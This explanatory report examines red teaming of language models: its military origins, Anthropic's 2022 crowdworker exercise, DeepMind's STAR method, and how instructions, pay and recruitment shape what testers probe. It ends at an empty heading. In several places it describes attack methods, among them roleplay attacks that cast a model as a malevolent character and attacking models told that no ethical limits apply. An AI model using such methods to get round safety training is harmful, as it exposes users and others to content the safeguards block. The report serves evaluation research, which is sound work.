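# Red teaming as an evaluation method for language models: letting testers choose what is tested

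## What is red teaming, and how does it differ from a fixed test?

In red teaming, people or programs test a system by trying to make it fail. Armies use it on war plans, and security specialists use it on computer networks. AI developers now use it on language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, mostly to find out what harmful things someone could get a model to produce.

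A language model is trained on an enormous amount of writing to take in text and produce a likely continuation. The text a user gives it, whether one question or a long conversation, is called the prompt. The continuation is partly random, so the same prompt can produce a harmless reply on one try and a harmful one on the next. Much human writing is unpleasant, and a model with no further training readily reproduces it. Developers therefore train the model further, aiming for useful and harmless replies, and the result is called a safety-trained model.

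One widely used way to make a model less harmful is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, describe a version from the AI company Anthropic. A person talking to the model sees two candidate replies at each turn and picks the more harmful one. The developer uses many such choices to train a second model, called a preference model, which predicts people's choices and gives any new reply a harmlessness score. A lower score means a more harmful reply. The developer then has the language model produce replies, scores them, and adjusts the model towards replies that score well. A model could earn a good harmlessness score by refusing to help with anything, so Ganguli and colleagues also trained their preference model on helpfulness.

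*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), which draws on experience from Microsoft's AI red team, reports that RLHF makes harmful replies harder to draw out but "by no means impossible". Because training doesn't install a rule against such replies, testers have to look for them.

In a fixed test, also called a benchmark or static evaluation, the developer chooses a set of prompts and a scoring rule before testing starts, and every model gets the same prompts. In red teaming, a tester tries to make the model fail, reading each answer before choosing the next prompt.

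### From war games to chatbots

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the "red" in red teaming to *Kriegsspiel*, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in the early nineteenth century, in which blue pieces stood for the Prussians and red for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, ran simulations for the US government in which the red team played the Soviet Union. In the 1980s, the National Security Agency applied the idea to computers, using red teams that acted as attackers and looked for weaknesses in classified systems. By 2018, the practice was common enough in the military and computer security that *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) proposed it for AI as well. The report described systematic stress-testing of real AI systems as having only just begun.

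It is harder to judge whether an attack succeeded on a chatbot than on a network, because a network tester either gets in or does not, while someone has to decide whether a chatbot's reply is bad. *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?*, a 2023 article from the Georgetown University think tank CSET, points out that getting a chatbot past its restrictions by wording alone may involve no hacking, and that some experts see it as closer to stress-testing software. CSET's *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming* (2025) still listed what it means to "break" a model among the open questions. Majumdar and colleagues object that AI red teams mostly look for flaws in a finished model, whereas military red teams were there to question the plan itself. This describes the practice fairly, but whether it is a fault depends on the purpose of the exercise. Anyone who wants to know how a particular model behaves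 can hardly avoid testing the finished model.

In 2016 Microsoft took down its chatbot Tay after users got it to send racist and sexual messages to more than 50,000 followers. The company explained that it had prepared for many types of abuse but had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack". *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) opens with that quotation. A longer checklist would have helped only if someone had thought to include that attack.

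Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019), in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, adapted an idea from secure programming to find missing test items. They asked crowdworkers, people who do small tasks online, to attack a classifier, a program that sorts messages into offensive and safe. The workers wrote messages that they found offensive but expected the classifier to pass as safe. They had two tries for each point and saw how the classifier responded, so they could learn its weaknesses. The researchers then retrained the classifier on the messages it had wrongly passed and sent workers back to attack the new version, for three rounds of 1,000 messages each. To avoid imposing their own definition of "offensive", the researchers used an everyday standard that covered any message that would be out of place in a friendly chat with a new online acquaintance.

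The best early evidence that an opponent changes what people write comes from a comparison by Dinan and colleagues. They collected another 3,000 offensive messages under the same instructions, except that workers had no classifier to fool. About 18% of these messages contained profanity, against less than 3% in every adversarial round. Workers trying to fool a classifier relied more on negation, figures of speech and facts about the world. A classifier trained on the plain messages scored 88 out of 100 on a test built from plain messages, but 42 on a test built from adversarial ones. (The score, called F1, combines the share of offensive messages that the classifier flags with the share of flagged messages that are offensive.) Part of the drop is due to the test's design, because the adversarial test holds only offensive messages that had already fooled a closely related classifier. Still,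 a developer who used only the plain test would have thought the classifier needed little more work.

In *Bot-Adversarial Dialogue for Safe Conversational Agents* (2021), Xu, Ju and colleagues had crowdworkers attack the chatbot itself instead of the classifier. The crowdworkers held 14-turn conversations with several chatbots, talking naturally while trying to goad them into unsafe replies. They labeled each reply as safe or unsafe, and for the unsafe ones guessed what share of the population would agree. Three other people then checked the labels. The study produced 5,784 conversations. By then the exercise had the form it mostly still has, in which a person talks to a live model without a script. In 2022, Ganguli and colleagues and Perez and colleagues applied it to much larger language models. Ganguli's group hired people as testers, while Perez's group used another language model to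 attack.

### Who decides what

In any safety test, people decide which quality of the model to probe, which input to use, and what counts as failure.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give a more formal version for attacks that try to get a model to comply with harmful requests. They specify a test by three things:

- success criteria, a function that takes a harmful prompt and the model's response and returns 1 if the response is the undesirable kind and 0 if not;
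- a distribution over the harmful requests that an attacker might make;
- conditions, meaning the constraints, resources and information that the attacker works with.

The criteria, distribution and conditions roughly match the three decisions. The criteria define what counts as failure, the distribution determines which qualities are tested and how often, and the conditions limit the inputs available. Chouldechova and colleagues complain that researchers tend to go straight from a vague word such as "safety" to a dataset and a judge, the person or program that decides whether an attack succeeded. Researchers who do this have still made all three decisions but haven't written them down.

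An imaginary furniture shop shows how the decisions can move. The shop has a customer-service chatbot and accepts returns for 30 days.

For a fixed test, the developer of a shop's chatbot decides to check the returns policy, writes 200 questions about returns, and counts any answer that gives the wrong number of days as a failure. The person running the test doesn't choose the topic, the questions or what counts as a failure. Next month's version of the chatbot gets the same 200 questions, so the shop can compare the two scores.

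In directed red teaming, the developer still chooses the quality to test and usually the standard for failure, but a tester supplies the input. The assignment might be to play a customer whose sofa arrived six weeks ago and get the chatbot to promise a refund. The tester tries one story, reads the reply, and then tries a better one.

In open-ended red teaming, the developer might ask testers only to make the chatbot do something the shop would regret. One tester tries to get refunds, as many others do. Another gets the chatbot to recommend a competitor. A third, who has small children, asks whether a tall bookcase needs to be fixed to the wall, and the chatbot says it doesn't. Nobody at the shop had listed furniture safety as something to test. The parent also judges this reply to be a serious failure, while the shop's managers might have worried more about the chatbot recommending a competitor.

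| Decision | Fixed test | Directed red teaming | Open-ended red teaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which quality to probe | Developer, in advance | Developer, in the assignment | Tester |
| Which input to use | Developer, in advance | Tester, within the assignment | Tester |
| What counts as failure | Developer, in a scoring rule | Usually the developer, in a rule that a judge applies | Often the tester |

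*STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) describes a real exercise of the directed kind at Google DeepMind. A program wrote a new instruction for each conversation by filling in a template. Each instruction named the rule in the company's safety policy that the tester should get the model to break, how adversarial to be (low, medium or high), and what kind of use to imitate, such as a search for information. For rules on hate speech and stereotypes, it also named a demographic group to target. The tester chose only the topic, and had to commit to it before starting. Two other people then rated whether the model had broken the rule, and a third added a rating when the first two were far apart.

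Many exercises fall between the columns of the table. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 exercises and methods, 38 of them manual and 190 automated. Some instructions invited testers to surface any harmful behaviour, while others named a single risk area such as medicine. Some did not define harm, and others listed many categories with criteria for each. A tester may be free to choose any topic but still have to use someone else's definition of harm.

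### Starting from a list of harms, or ending with one

Letting testers choose what to test also changes where the categories of harm come from. Top-down testing starts from a harm taxonomy, a list of harm categories drawn up in advance, and gathers attacks for each category. An attack is one attempt, of one or more messages, to make the model misbehave. Bottom-up testing collects the attacks first and sorts them into categories afterwards. Fixed tests are often top-down, but the DeepMind exercise was also top-down even though it used live testers throughout.

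The argument for working top-down is better coverage. Testers left to themselves drift towards weaknesses that are familiar or easy to exploit, as Weidinger and colleagues warn, so they produce many similar attacks and leave other weaknesses untested. Ganguli and colleagues, who worked bottom-up, report that they saw no attacks aimed at their models' ability to write programs, even though the training data included Python code. A list that included "harmful code" would have exposed this gap at once.

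However, a taxonomy includes only the harms its creators thought of. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that benchmarks in general measure "preexisting notions of harm", so they can't be relied on when a model gains a new ability, such as persuasion, whose dangers nobody yet understands well. Ganguli and colleagues offer a little evidence for this limitation. When reviewers labelled a sample of attacks with a set of 20 topic tags, "Other" was one of the common choices. Testers may have found harms outside the usual lists, or the tags may just have been poorly defined, and we can't tell which from the count alone.

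The bottom-up sorting also relied partly on existing lists. Ganguli and colleagues based their tags on the 100 most harmful conversations in their data, along with published taxonomies and industry content-moderation guidelines. They suggest combining both approaches, which seems sensible but leaves open how much of the testers' time should go to each.

### A loose use of the term

Much of the published "red teaming" involves no live tester. In *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026), a security team red teamed two models with software that expanded 808 prompts from five datasets into about 15,000, using eight attack strategies. The simpler strategies alter each prompt in a preset way, so it makes little difference who runs the software. In the most advanced one, which was also called red teaming, an attacking model writes each new message as the conversation goes along, for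 up to 20 turns.

Practitioners also use the term "red-teaming datasets" for ready-made collections of attack prompts, which adds to the confusion. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who build or use such datasets and compared four well-known ones. The four rest on different ideas of harm. One defines harm as whatever human raters preferred to call harmful, another as a breach of the model's own safety constraints, and a third by a standard taxonomy that includes violence, hate and self-harm. Anyone who downloads such a dataset also gets its creators' definition of failure.

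Researchers disagree about how broadly to define red teaming. Chouldechova and colleagues use the term for all adversarial testing, though they concede that the usage has become too broad and that automation blurs the distinction between red teaming and benchmarking. Bullwinkel and colleagues want to keep the two separate. They say benchmarks make it easy to compare many models on the same data, whereas red teaming takes far more human effort and can reveal kinds of harm that no dataset yet covers. Feffer and colleagues excluded static attack templates from their review.

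From here on, this report uses "red teaming" in the narrower sense, which is more helpful for asking what happens when testers choose the tests. It means testing in which a person or program makes up attacks during the exercise, usually in response to what the target model (the model under test) has already said. A stored set of attack prompts run unchanged is a fixed test, even if red teamers wrote every prompt. Some studies contain both. Xu and colleagues collected adversarial conversations through red teaming, then set aside 180 of them and used those as a fixed test for each chatbot they wanted to compare.

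## How does an exercise hand the choice of tests to the testers?

Ganguli and colleagues published the fullest description of an open-ended exercise. Anthropic collected the attacks between November 2021 and June 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and the largest model in the study had 52 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. The results are too old to judge a current model by, but the method is still worth following step by step because the researchers documented their instructions, interface and scoring, and released the attacks for others to analyse.

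The testers were 324 crowdworkers in the United States, 307 of them from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. They made 38,961 attacks, each a conversation with a chat assistant. Each job consisted of five conversations, usually on five different topics. Workers could take more than one job, and a small minority took so many that they wrote most of the attacks.

### What Anthropic told the testers

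The instructions ran to 169 words, by the count of Feffer and colleagues, who reprint them. Testers had to "make the AI behave badly" and draw "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things" out of it. Anthropic asked them to be creative and to raise sensitive subjects with open questions, instead of settling for obvious profanity. Four sample topics followed, with a request to make up others:

- talk about people from different cultures, and see whether the replies are stereotyped or thoughtful;
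- hold a general conversation, and get the AI to wander off into inappropriate or unhelpful remarks;
- ask for help with something illegal, such as robbing a bank;
- get the AI to say something offensive without asking for it directly, for instance by having it discuss a subject in the manner of an extremist.

Ganguli and colleagues deliberately left "harmful" undefined in the instructions for Anthropic's exercise, because they regarded harm as complex and subjective and preferred to rely on the testers' own judgement. Xu and colleagues had earlier told their crowdworkers to aim for hate speech, personal attacks or profanity, and explained what each one meant. Getting the chatbot to help with cheating in an exam would not have met Xu's instructions, but it would have counted as a success in Anthropic's exercise if the tester thought it was one.

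Most organisers have kept more control over what is tested than Anthropic did. Feffer and colleagues classed five manual exercises as open-ended and 21 as aimed at specific categories of harm.

Before each attack, the tester wrote a short description of what they planned to do. This encouraged testers to think of something original and stay on one topic. The researchers also used the descriptions as a rough measure of how harmful each attack was meant to be, so they could check whether some models looked worse only because they had faced more harmful attacks. Accounting for this didn't change the main results. Testers could choose their own subjects, partly so that they could avoid any they would find upsetting.

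The conversation then lasted about four turns, though Anthropic set no strict limit and many conversations were shorter. At each turn, the tester saw two replies and picked the more harmful one. Because a model's replies are partly random, showing two gave the tester twice as many chances to catch a bad one. Each choice also produced a labeled pair of replies, which Anthropic needed for training.

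At the end, testers rated their own success from 0 ("Not successful") to 4 ("Very successful"). The ratings clustered at the two ends of the scale, with more at 0 than at 4, and testers reported success in about 35% of attacks. Other people who read the conversations often disagreed with the testers' ratings.

The testers didn't know which model they were talking to. There were four kinds, each in three sizes:

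- a plain language model;
- a prompted model, which had examples of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant to imitate;
- a rejection-sampling model, which drafted 16 replies and showed the tester only the two that a preference model scored as least harmful;
- a model trained with RLHF.

Because testers didn't know which model they were attacking, its reputation couldn't influence their choices or ratings. Anthropic also assigned testers to models at random, which makes it less likely that one model faced only the most skilful attackers. However, the assignment can't have been random across all four kinds of model for the whole eight months, because the rejection-sampling and RLHF models both depended on a preference model that Anthropic trained on attacks it had already collected. This is also why the largest prompted model, whose conversations supplied the training data, received 17,739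 attacks, 46% of the total. Ganguli and colleagues later reanalysed the results with a statistical adjustment for differences between testers, and their main findings held.

### How a conversation becomes one number

Anthropic trained its preference model on these choices, adjusting the harmlessness scores to fit them. In the usual formula for such models, if reply A scores *a* and reply B scores *b*, the chance that a person picks A as the more harmful is

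1 / (1 + e^(*a* − *b*)).

If A and B have equal scores, the chance is 50%. If A scores two points lower, the chance is about 88%. This formula uses only the gap between the scores, so a score of zero doesn't mark a boundary between harmless and harmful.

In an invented example, a tester called Rosa types that she plans to get the AI to help her win the office baking contest with a shop-bought cake. She first asks what makes a cake look homemade. The AI gives two replies, both with harmless tips about icing. She has to choose one, so she picks the reply about hiding small flaws. The preference model later scores that reply at 1.8.

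Next Rosa admits that the cake will come from a bakery. One reply suggests entering it as a joke. The other explains how to rough up the icing, so she picks that one, which scores −0.6. Then she asks what to tell a colleague who wants the recipe. One reply suggests changing the subject (0.6), and the other invents a grandmother in Lisbon and a handwritten recipe card (−1.4). Rosa picks the second reply, and the formula gives that choice an 88% chance. Finally she asks for a rumour that her main rival cheats. Both replies are refusals, and the one she picks, more or less at random, scores 1.4. She rates the attack 3 because she got the lie but not the rumour.

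The four replies Rosa picked score 1.8, −0.6, −1.4 and 1.4. Ganguli and colleagues score the whole conversation by the lowest of these, −1.4, which they call the minimum harmlessness score. The average, 0.3, would have made the assistant look fairly well behaved.

Each score depends on everything that came before the reply. For example, a suggestion to rough up some icing would be ordinary advice without the earlier mention of the bakery.

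Taking the minimum makes sense if one bad reply is enough to do harm, and the researchers chose it as a cautious summary of the model's behaviour. But the assistant's refusal to spread a rumour doesn't raise its score, and a model that had lied in all four replies could also score −1.4. Longer conversations also have more chances to produce a low score, and Anthropic didn't fix the length. Ganguli and colleagues report that using the average instead made no significant difference to their results, so these problems probably matter more for judging one conversation than for comparing models. The minimum score tended to be lower when testers rated their attacks as more successful, but the two measures differed enough that the researchers reported both.

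Rosa's attack also produced four labelled pairs for training, but two were nearly worthless because she had no real preference. Anthropic's companion paper, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), explains that workers could mark how strongly they preferred a reply, and that the researchers left out the pairs with the weakest preference. The paper also reports that when testers were asked to choose the more harmful reply, their choices pushed conversations in a harmful direction. The researchers believed this made it harder to train a model to be both helpful and harmless, and they recommended that others let people choose the better reply instead.

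So Anthropic ended up with an unwritten working definition of harm, which was whatever the preference model had learned from thousands of choices by people like Rosa. The most prolific testers influenced it most. Some of those choices also required knowledge the testers may not have had. Ganguli and colleagues point out that judging a reply about making drugs takes some knowledge of chemistry, and they didn't know which of their testers had any.

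### What the testers chose to probe

Since the researchers hadn't started from a list of harms, they had to find out afterwards what their testers had tried. They first mapped all the attacks. A language model represents the text it reads as long lists of numbers, and texts with similar meanings tend to get similar numbers. The researchers averaged these numbers over each conversation and used the program UMAP to reduce the averages to two dimensions, so that similar conversations should sit close together on the map. They then looked for clusters and labelled them by hand.

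The labels, which Ganguli and colleagues reproduce in a short memo on the study, include identity theft, digital piracy, making and smuggling drugs, racist language, offensive jokes, insults about people's looks, harmful health information, cheating, and doxxing (publishing someone's private details). Some clusters surprised the researchers, such as a small one about animal abuse and another in which testers subtly tried to draw out misinformation. Another 916 attacks sought personal information, and the model invented at least some of the addresses it supplied.

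The testers also rated their attempts as more successful when they asked for advice on violence than when they tried to get offensive language, and more successful with misinformation than with piracy.

One label on the map reads "offensive terms starting with given letter", an odd idea for many people to have independently. Ganguli and colleagues explain that some workers were reusing a sentence, changing only the target of the insult and the letter. Workers paid per job have a reason to do this. A tester with a free choice may well choose whatever is quickest, so a cluster can also form because an attack was easy to repeat.

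For a closer look at the topics, the researchers took a random sample of 1,000 conversations, half with the largest prompted model and half with the largest RLHF model. Three reviewers read each conversation, and each of them could give it up to two of 20 topic tags. The five commonest were:

- discrimination and injustice;
- hate speech and offensive language;
- violence and incitement;
- non-violent unethical behaviour, such as lying and cheating;
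- bullying and harassment.

Among these five, attacks aimed at non-violent unethical behaviour succeeded relatively often, and the researchers suggest that they may be subtler. Rosa's cake would be an example, as an assistant that refuses to write a racist joke might still help with the icing. Tags for child abuse, self-harm, sexual exploitation, terrorism and animal abuse were less common.

Reviewers also used the tag "Other" often, which Ganguli and colleagues took as a sign that no fixed list is likely to cover everything. Vague tags may explain part of this, but plenty of attacks didn't fit the list even though the researchers had written it with hindsight. A developer who wrote a list before the exercise would have known less, and a fixed test built from that list would probably have contained nothing like many of the attacks tagged "Other". The researchers might easily have left animal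 abuse out of a test of their own, since the cluster of attacks about it surprised them.

Outside researchers have since sorted the same attacks and got a different ranking. In *Risk and Response in Large Language Models*, Harandizadeh, Salinas and Morstatter (2024) found reviewers' tags on only 742 of the released conversations, so they used a program that groups texts by topic. The program found 38 topics but assigned 11,365 conversations (29%) to none of them. The researchers then matched the topics to the broad categories of a published harm taxonomy. "Malicious uses" had the most attacks, with 12,397. Discrimination and hateful content had 9,907, and information hazards, meaning leaks of private or dangerous information, had 1,713.

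The rankings differ partly because "malicious uses" is a broad heading that covers kinds of wrongdoing Anthropic's reviewers tagged separately. The reviewers also read conversations with only two of the twelve models. In both counts, testers mostly tried to get bigotry or help with wrongdoing, and which of the two comes first depends on how finely the categories are divided.

### What the testers didn't try

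The testers' freedom also left gaps, most clearly a lack of attacks involving computer code. Weidinger and colleagues later found much the same gap when they grouped conversations from several sources by subject. One group, covering software and image analysis, contained only one of the 3,767 Anthropic conversations in their sample, but 426 of 3,165 real conversations in which users of another system had flagged the model's behaviour as undesirable.

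This comparison is evidence that Anthropic's testers hardly ever treated the assistant as something that writes code. The instructions may have contributed to this, since they introduced the AI as an assistant meant "to be helpful in conversation" and none of the four sample topics involved software. The comparison doesn't mean that the testers missed hundreds of harmful failures. The real users had a different system, and someone who flags a reply about software may just be annoyed that the program doesn't work.

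Anthropic's own staff found another gap while informally attacking the RLHF model. They discovered what they call roleplay attacks, which exploit the model's helpfulness by asking it to play a malevolent character. Ganguli and colleagues report that this type of attack is missing from the released data, which is surprising because the sample topic about extremists comes close to suggesting it. Perhaps few testers followed that suggestion, or perhaps the researchers counted an extremist's opinions as a different type of attack. The staff also had an advantage over the crowdworkers, who didn't know which model they were attacking and usually moved on after a few turns. The staff knew which model it was and could learn how it tended to respond.

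In a third example, specialists who red teamed the image generator DALL·E 2 reported problems with copyright and trademarks, a category that Ganguli and colleagues neither found nor considered.

In each case, the researchers could see the gap only by comparing the attacks with the models' training data, their own staff's attempts, or another team's report. An attack that nobody has thought of will be missing from both the data and the list of gaps.

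Ganguli and colleagues acknowledge that they could have mentioned code in the instructions. They chose to prescribe less to encourage creativity, but admit they don't know the right balance. They also think testers with more specialist knowledge might have tried attacks involving code unprompted.

A sentence about code in the instructions would have taken almost no effort to add and is unlikely to have stifled anyone. But an organiser can only suggest topics they have already thought of, and testers who follow suggestions have less time for their own ideas. With 20 suggestions, the instructions would amount to a harm taxonomy, and testers might never have got round to animal abuse. Weidinger and colleagues accepted that drawback when they assigned each tester a rule to break. Their method makes sure that someone tests every rule in the company's policy, but it gives testers little reason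 to look for harms outside it. An organiser with enough money could run open-ended sessions first, look for gaps, and then assign testers to fill them. That way, the suggestions wouldn't narrow what people tried in the open-ended sessions.

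## How much do instructions and recruitment still decide what gets probed?

Even when testers choose their own topics, the organiser can influence what they test by writing the instructions and deciding whom to recruit.

### Thirteen ways in which instructions differ

In their review of 228 exercises and methods, Feffer and colleagues found that instructions vary along 13 dimensions.

| Dimension | One end of the range | The other end |
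|---|---|---|
| Harms to look for | Any bad behaviour | One named area, such as medicine |
| Length | A single line | Several hundred words |
| Examples | None | Complete worked attacks |
| Definition of harm | None | Many categories, with criteria for each |
| Testers' expertise | No requirement | Licensed professionals |
| System under attack | A chatbot in a chat window | A working AI agent, reached through software |
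| Rules of conduct | A list of forbidden actions | An order to ignore ethical limits |
| Tester's role | Writing prompts only | Separate roles for prompting, judging and reporting |
| Evaluation | A yes-or-no mark afterwards | A score that guides the next attempt |
| Form of the findings | Free | A compulsory template |
| Time | Thirty minutes | Two weeks |
| Timing | Everyone together at an event | Each tester alone, at any hour |
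| Incentives | Pay or prizes | An appeal to help make AI safer |

The rules of conduct depend heavily on whether the tester is a person or a model. Organisers usually tell people what they mustn't do. One group of security professionals, for instance, was allowed to report that an attacker could delete data, but not to delete any themselves. By contrast, organisers often tell attacking models that no ethical limits apply, perhaps because the models' safety training would otherwise make them refuse.

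Two exercises can test the same system for the same kind of harm and differ in almost all of these properties. Readers often can't see the differences, because some published reports mention red teaming without describing the instructions.

Instructions for human testers also tend to name a particular field, and Feffer and colleagues think this may be because organisers want to use the testers' expertise. Of the manual exercises they sorted by expertise, nine recruited specialists in some field, four recruited experienced red teamers, and only three relied on crowdworkers or the general public. One exercise recruited both specialists and experienced red teamers. Recruitment and instructions therefore often direct testers to the same topics, since an organiser who recruits doctors will probably ask them about medicine.

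### What happens when only the instructions change

Feffer and colleagues then tested how much the wording matters, starting with five real sets of instructions for human testers. Two came from the early Anthropic and Meta crowdworker studies. The others came from KAIST, a South Korean university; Gray Swan, an AI security company; and the UK's AI Security Institute. They had a language model rewrite each set to ask for a particular harm while roughly keeping its original form.

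The rewritten instructions covered three areas of harm (loss of autonomy, physical harm and psychological harm), each described at three levels of detail. For physical harm, the broadest version named only that area, the middle one named loss of life, and the most specific added an example, a request for help making a particular poison. With five sets of instructions, this gave 45 versions.

The testers in this experiment were AI agents. One model wrote 100 prompts for each version and improved them with a published method, revising each prompt after seeing the target's reply. It attacked five target models, all with downloadable weights. Of the 22,500 attacks, 20,812 produced a valid result. Another model scored each reply from 1 to 10, and the researchers counted a score of 6 or more as a success. The attacker, the method and the scoring model stayed the same throughout.

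| Property of the instructions | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Broad area of harm | 18.3% |
| Narrower type of harm | 16.1% |
| Narrower type plus a specific example of it | 17.3% |
| With examples of what to try | 21.7% |
| Without examples | 14.4% |
| With a definition of harm | 15.1% |
| Without a definition | 18.7% |
| Shortest third | 18.0% |
| Middle third | 14.9% |
| Longest third | 19.2% |

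The level of detail in the instructions made little difference overall, and whether more detail helped depended on the type of harm. The most specific instructions had the highest success rate for psychological harm, at 22.7%, but the lowest for autonomy and physical harm. Against GLM-5.2, the largest of the five targets, 13.9% of attacks succeeded with the broadest physical-harm instructions but only 5.3% with the ones that mentioned the poison. Feffer and colleagues attribute this to the model's strong safeguards against such requests.

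It is hard to say how much of this comes from the level of detail itself, because the levels also differed in subject. Under autonomy, the broadest version was about restricting people's ability to make their own decisions, the middle level was copyright infringement, and the most specific version asked for a long passage from a novel. A developer may well have guarded against some of these better than others.

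Examples made the largest difference, about seven percentage points. But only two of the five original sets of instructions had examples, Anthropic's and the AI Security Institute's, and the researchers compared those two with the other three rather than adding or removing examples themselves. Anything else the two sets have in common could therefore explain the gap. The result for definitions has the same weakness, because only Meta and the AI Security Institute supplied any. The researchers also observed the length of the instructions rather than assigning it.

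Feffer and colleagues suggest that an example gives the attacker a pattern to imitate, while a formal definition of harm may make the attacker refuse. If that's right, the result for definitions may not apply to people, because a crowdworker who reads a definition of hate speech doesn't usually refuse to continue.

The researchers fitted a statistical model that separates the effect of the instructions from that of the target model. Switching to a different area of harm typically changed the odds of a successful attack (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by a factor of about 1.24, and switching to a different target model changed them by about 1.31. If an attack has a 17% chance of success, multiplying its odds by 1.24 raises that chance to about 20%, and multiplying them by 1.31 raises it to about 21%. In this experiment, the area of harm named in the instructions mattered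 nearly as much as which model was under attack.

Those two numbers are rough, because three areas of harm and five targets from only two families of models are very few from which to estimate a typical difference. A more varied set of targets might well have produced a figure above 1.31. The statistical model also accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in results, so it left most of what made a particular attack succeed or fail unexplained. Still, the main patterns held when Feffer and colleagues repeated the experiment with a leading proprietary model. That model succeeded more often as the attacker and was harder to attack as the target.

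A more serious limitation is that no people took part, and the researchers say that simulations can't replace studies of human testers. Language models are sensitive to small changes in wording. A person can ignore a suggestion, get bored, or remember something that happened at work. People might therefore respond less to the instructions than the agents did, but they also respond to things the experiment left out, such as pay.

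The experiment also couldn't show what testers would have looked for on their own, because every version named a harm. It measured how often attacks succeeded. Feffer and colleagues nevertheless conclude that coverage is "largely a design decision, not a discovery". That is close to true by definition for directed exercises, but it seems too strong for open-ended ones, because Anthropic's instructions mentioned neither animal abuse nor computer code, and its testers tried the first but not the second. The practical recommendation is more convincing. An organiser who publishes a success rate should also publish the instructions, or at least describe them along the 13 dimensions, because readers can't interpret the rate without that information.

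### A few people make most of the choices

In Anthropic's 2022 exercise, roughly 50 of the 324 workers (about 15%) made about 80% of the attacks. They averaged around 600 attacks each, while the other workers averaged fewer than 30. Because testers chose their own topics, those roughly 50 people chose the topics for most of the attacks.

Ganguli and colleagues estimated how good each worker was at drawing out replies with low harmlessness scores, and found that some were clearly better than average and others clearly worse. They adjusted statistically for these differences, but the adjustment couldn't show which topics a different 50 people would have tried.

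Pay probably made things worse. Most workers received between $7.50 and $9.50 for each set of five conversations, however good their attacks were, so they could earn more by working faster, for instance by reusing a sentence. In the STAR exercise at Google DeepMind, Weidinger and colleagues instead paid for time, at or above the local living wage, to remove the incentive to rush. Gray Swan's security professionals received $2,000 for ten hours.

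An organiser can also pay for results. According to Digital Watch's *Microsoft offers $5 million for cloud and AI vulnerabilities*, Microsoft ran a contest for security researchers with a 50% bonus for severe flaws. The contest covered security holes in products, but the same idea could work for testing what chatbots say. It would make trivial attacks less worthwhile and give the organiser back some control, because testers would look for whatever the organiser counts as severe. However, Weidinger and colleagues warn that rewards for easily recognised harms can lead testers to concentrate on the same few weaknesses.

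### How training shapes the search

A tester's training can affect what they look for. Of the 22 practitioners Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed, 20 saw red teaming as a search through an enormous space of possible prompts. They cared about how many attacks succeeded, how much of the space they covered, and how varied the attacks were. The other two had a background in natural language processing and saw red teaming as detecting bad content. One looked for replies in which a chatbot contradicted itself, and the other looked for hate speech.

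Nineteen of the 22 worked only with single prompts. The three who studied longer conversations included both people looking for bad content. That fits the idea that training matters, because a chatbot can contradict itself more easily over ten replies than in one. But only two people were looking for bad content, so it could also be chance.

Interviewees also made more personal judgements. One concentrated on illegal advice because it seemed the most important and "most straightforward" category, and gave less attention to fake news about celebrities. Another, building a set of prompts about social stigmas, kept only the stigmas that looked reasonable to his team and to people living in the United States. A third, who had moved abroad, struggled to decide whether prompts about smoking cannabis were harmful, since the law was different at home.

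All 22 interviewees had a background in computer science, and none had done red teaming with experts from outside the field. Some saw this as a problem. One pointed out that it takes a professional to judge whether instructions for making a poison gas are accurate. Most were PhD students and only three worked in industry, so the interviews aren't good evidence about teams inside large AI companies.

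The languages testers use also limit what they can find. One interviewee described asking a model, in English and in Chinese, whether using a phone for long periods damages the eyes. The English reply was harsh and sarcastic, telling the user that blindness was inevitable. The Chinese reply dismissed the worry and encouraged the user to carry on. A team that tested only in English would have missed the careless advice in Chinese. Translating the prompts would help in this case, but another interviewee warned that speaking several languages isn't the same as knowing several cultures. For example, "That's a good question" is a normal way to begin a reply in English but sounds odd in Korean.

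### Does a tester's background change what they find?

Ganguli and colleagues couldn't answer this question. Of the 115 workers who filled in their survey, 82% were white, one was Hispanic and none was under 25. But the survey was anonymous, so the researchers couldn't match the answers to each worker's attacks.

Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, recruited 20 testers for their experience of discrimination. All had attended universities outside Seoul, whose graduates face a widespread prejudice in South Korea that they are less able. The researchers asked them to draw out harmful replies about people like themselves, in sessions of two hours or more. The testers used their experience to devise strategies for finding bias. They also reported stress, though taking part gave them a greater sense of agency.

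This makes it plausible that experience helps, because someone who has faced that prejudice in a job interview knows how politely people can express it. However, every tester in the study belonged to the stereotyped group, so the study can't show which biases outsiders would have missed.

Weidinger and colleagues compared attacks by members of a demographic group with attacks by outsiders. When an assignment named a group, they aimed to have members carry out half of the attacks and outsiders the other half. Members got the model to break the assigned rule in 26% of attempts and outsiders in 29%, a difference that could be due to chance. Group membership made more difference when people judged the finished conversations. Members said the model had broken the rule in 45% of cases, compared with 39% for outsiders. The gap was clearest for hate speech, at 50% compared with 41%. Members were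 more likely to object to indirect references and supposedly positive stereotypes.

STAR assigned its testers a group to target and a rule to break, so its results don't show that organisers can recruit judges for their background and ignore the background of attackers. If background mainly affects what testers think to try, assigning the target would hide most of the effect. Someone who has never heard of the prejudice against regional universities may probe for it well once an instruction mentions it.

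### Recruiting from outside the company

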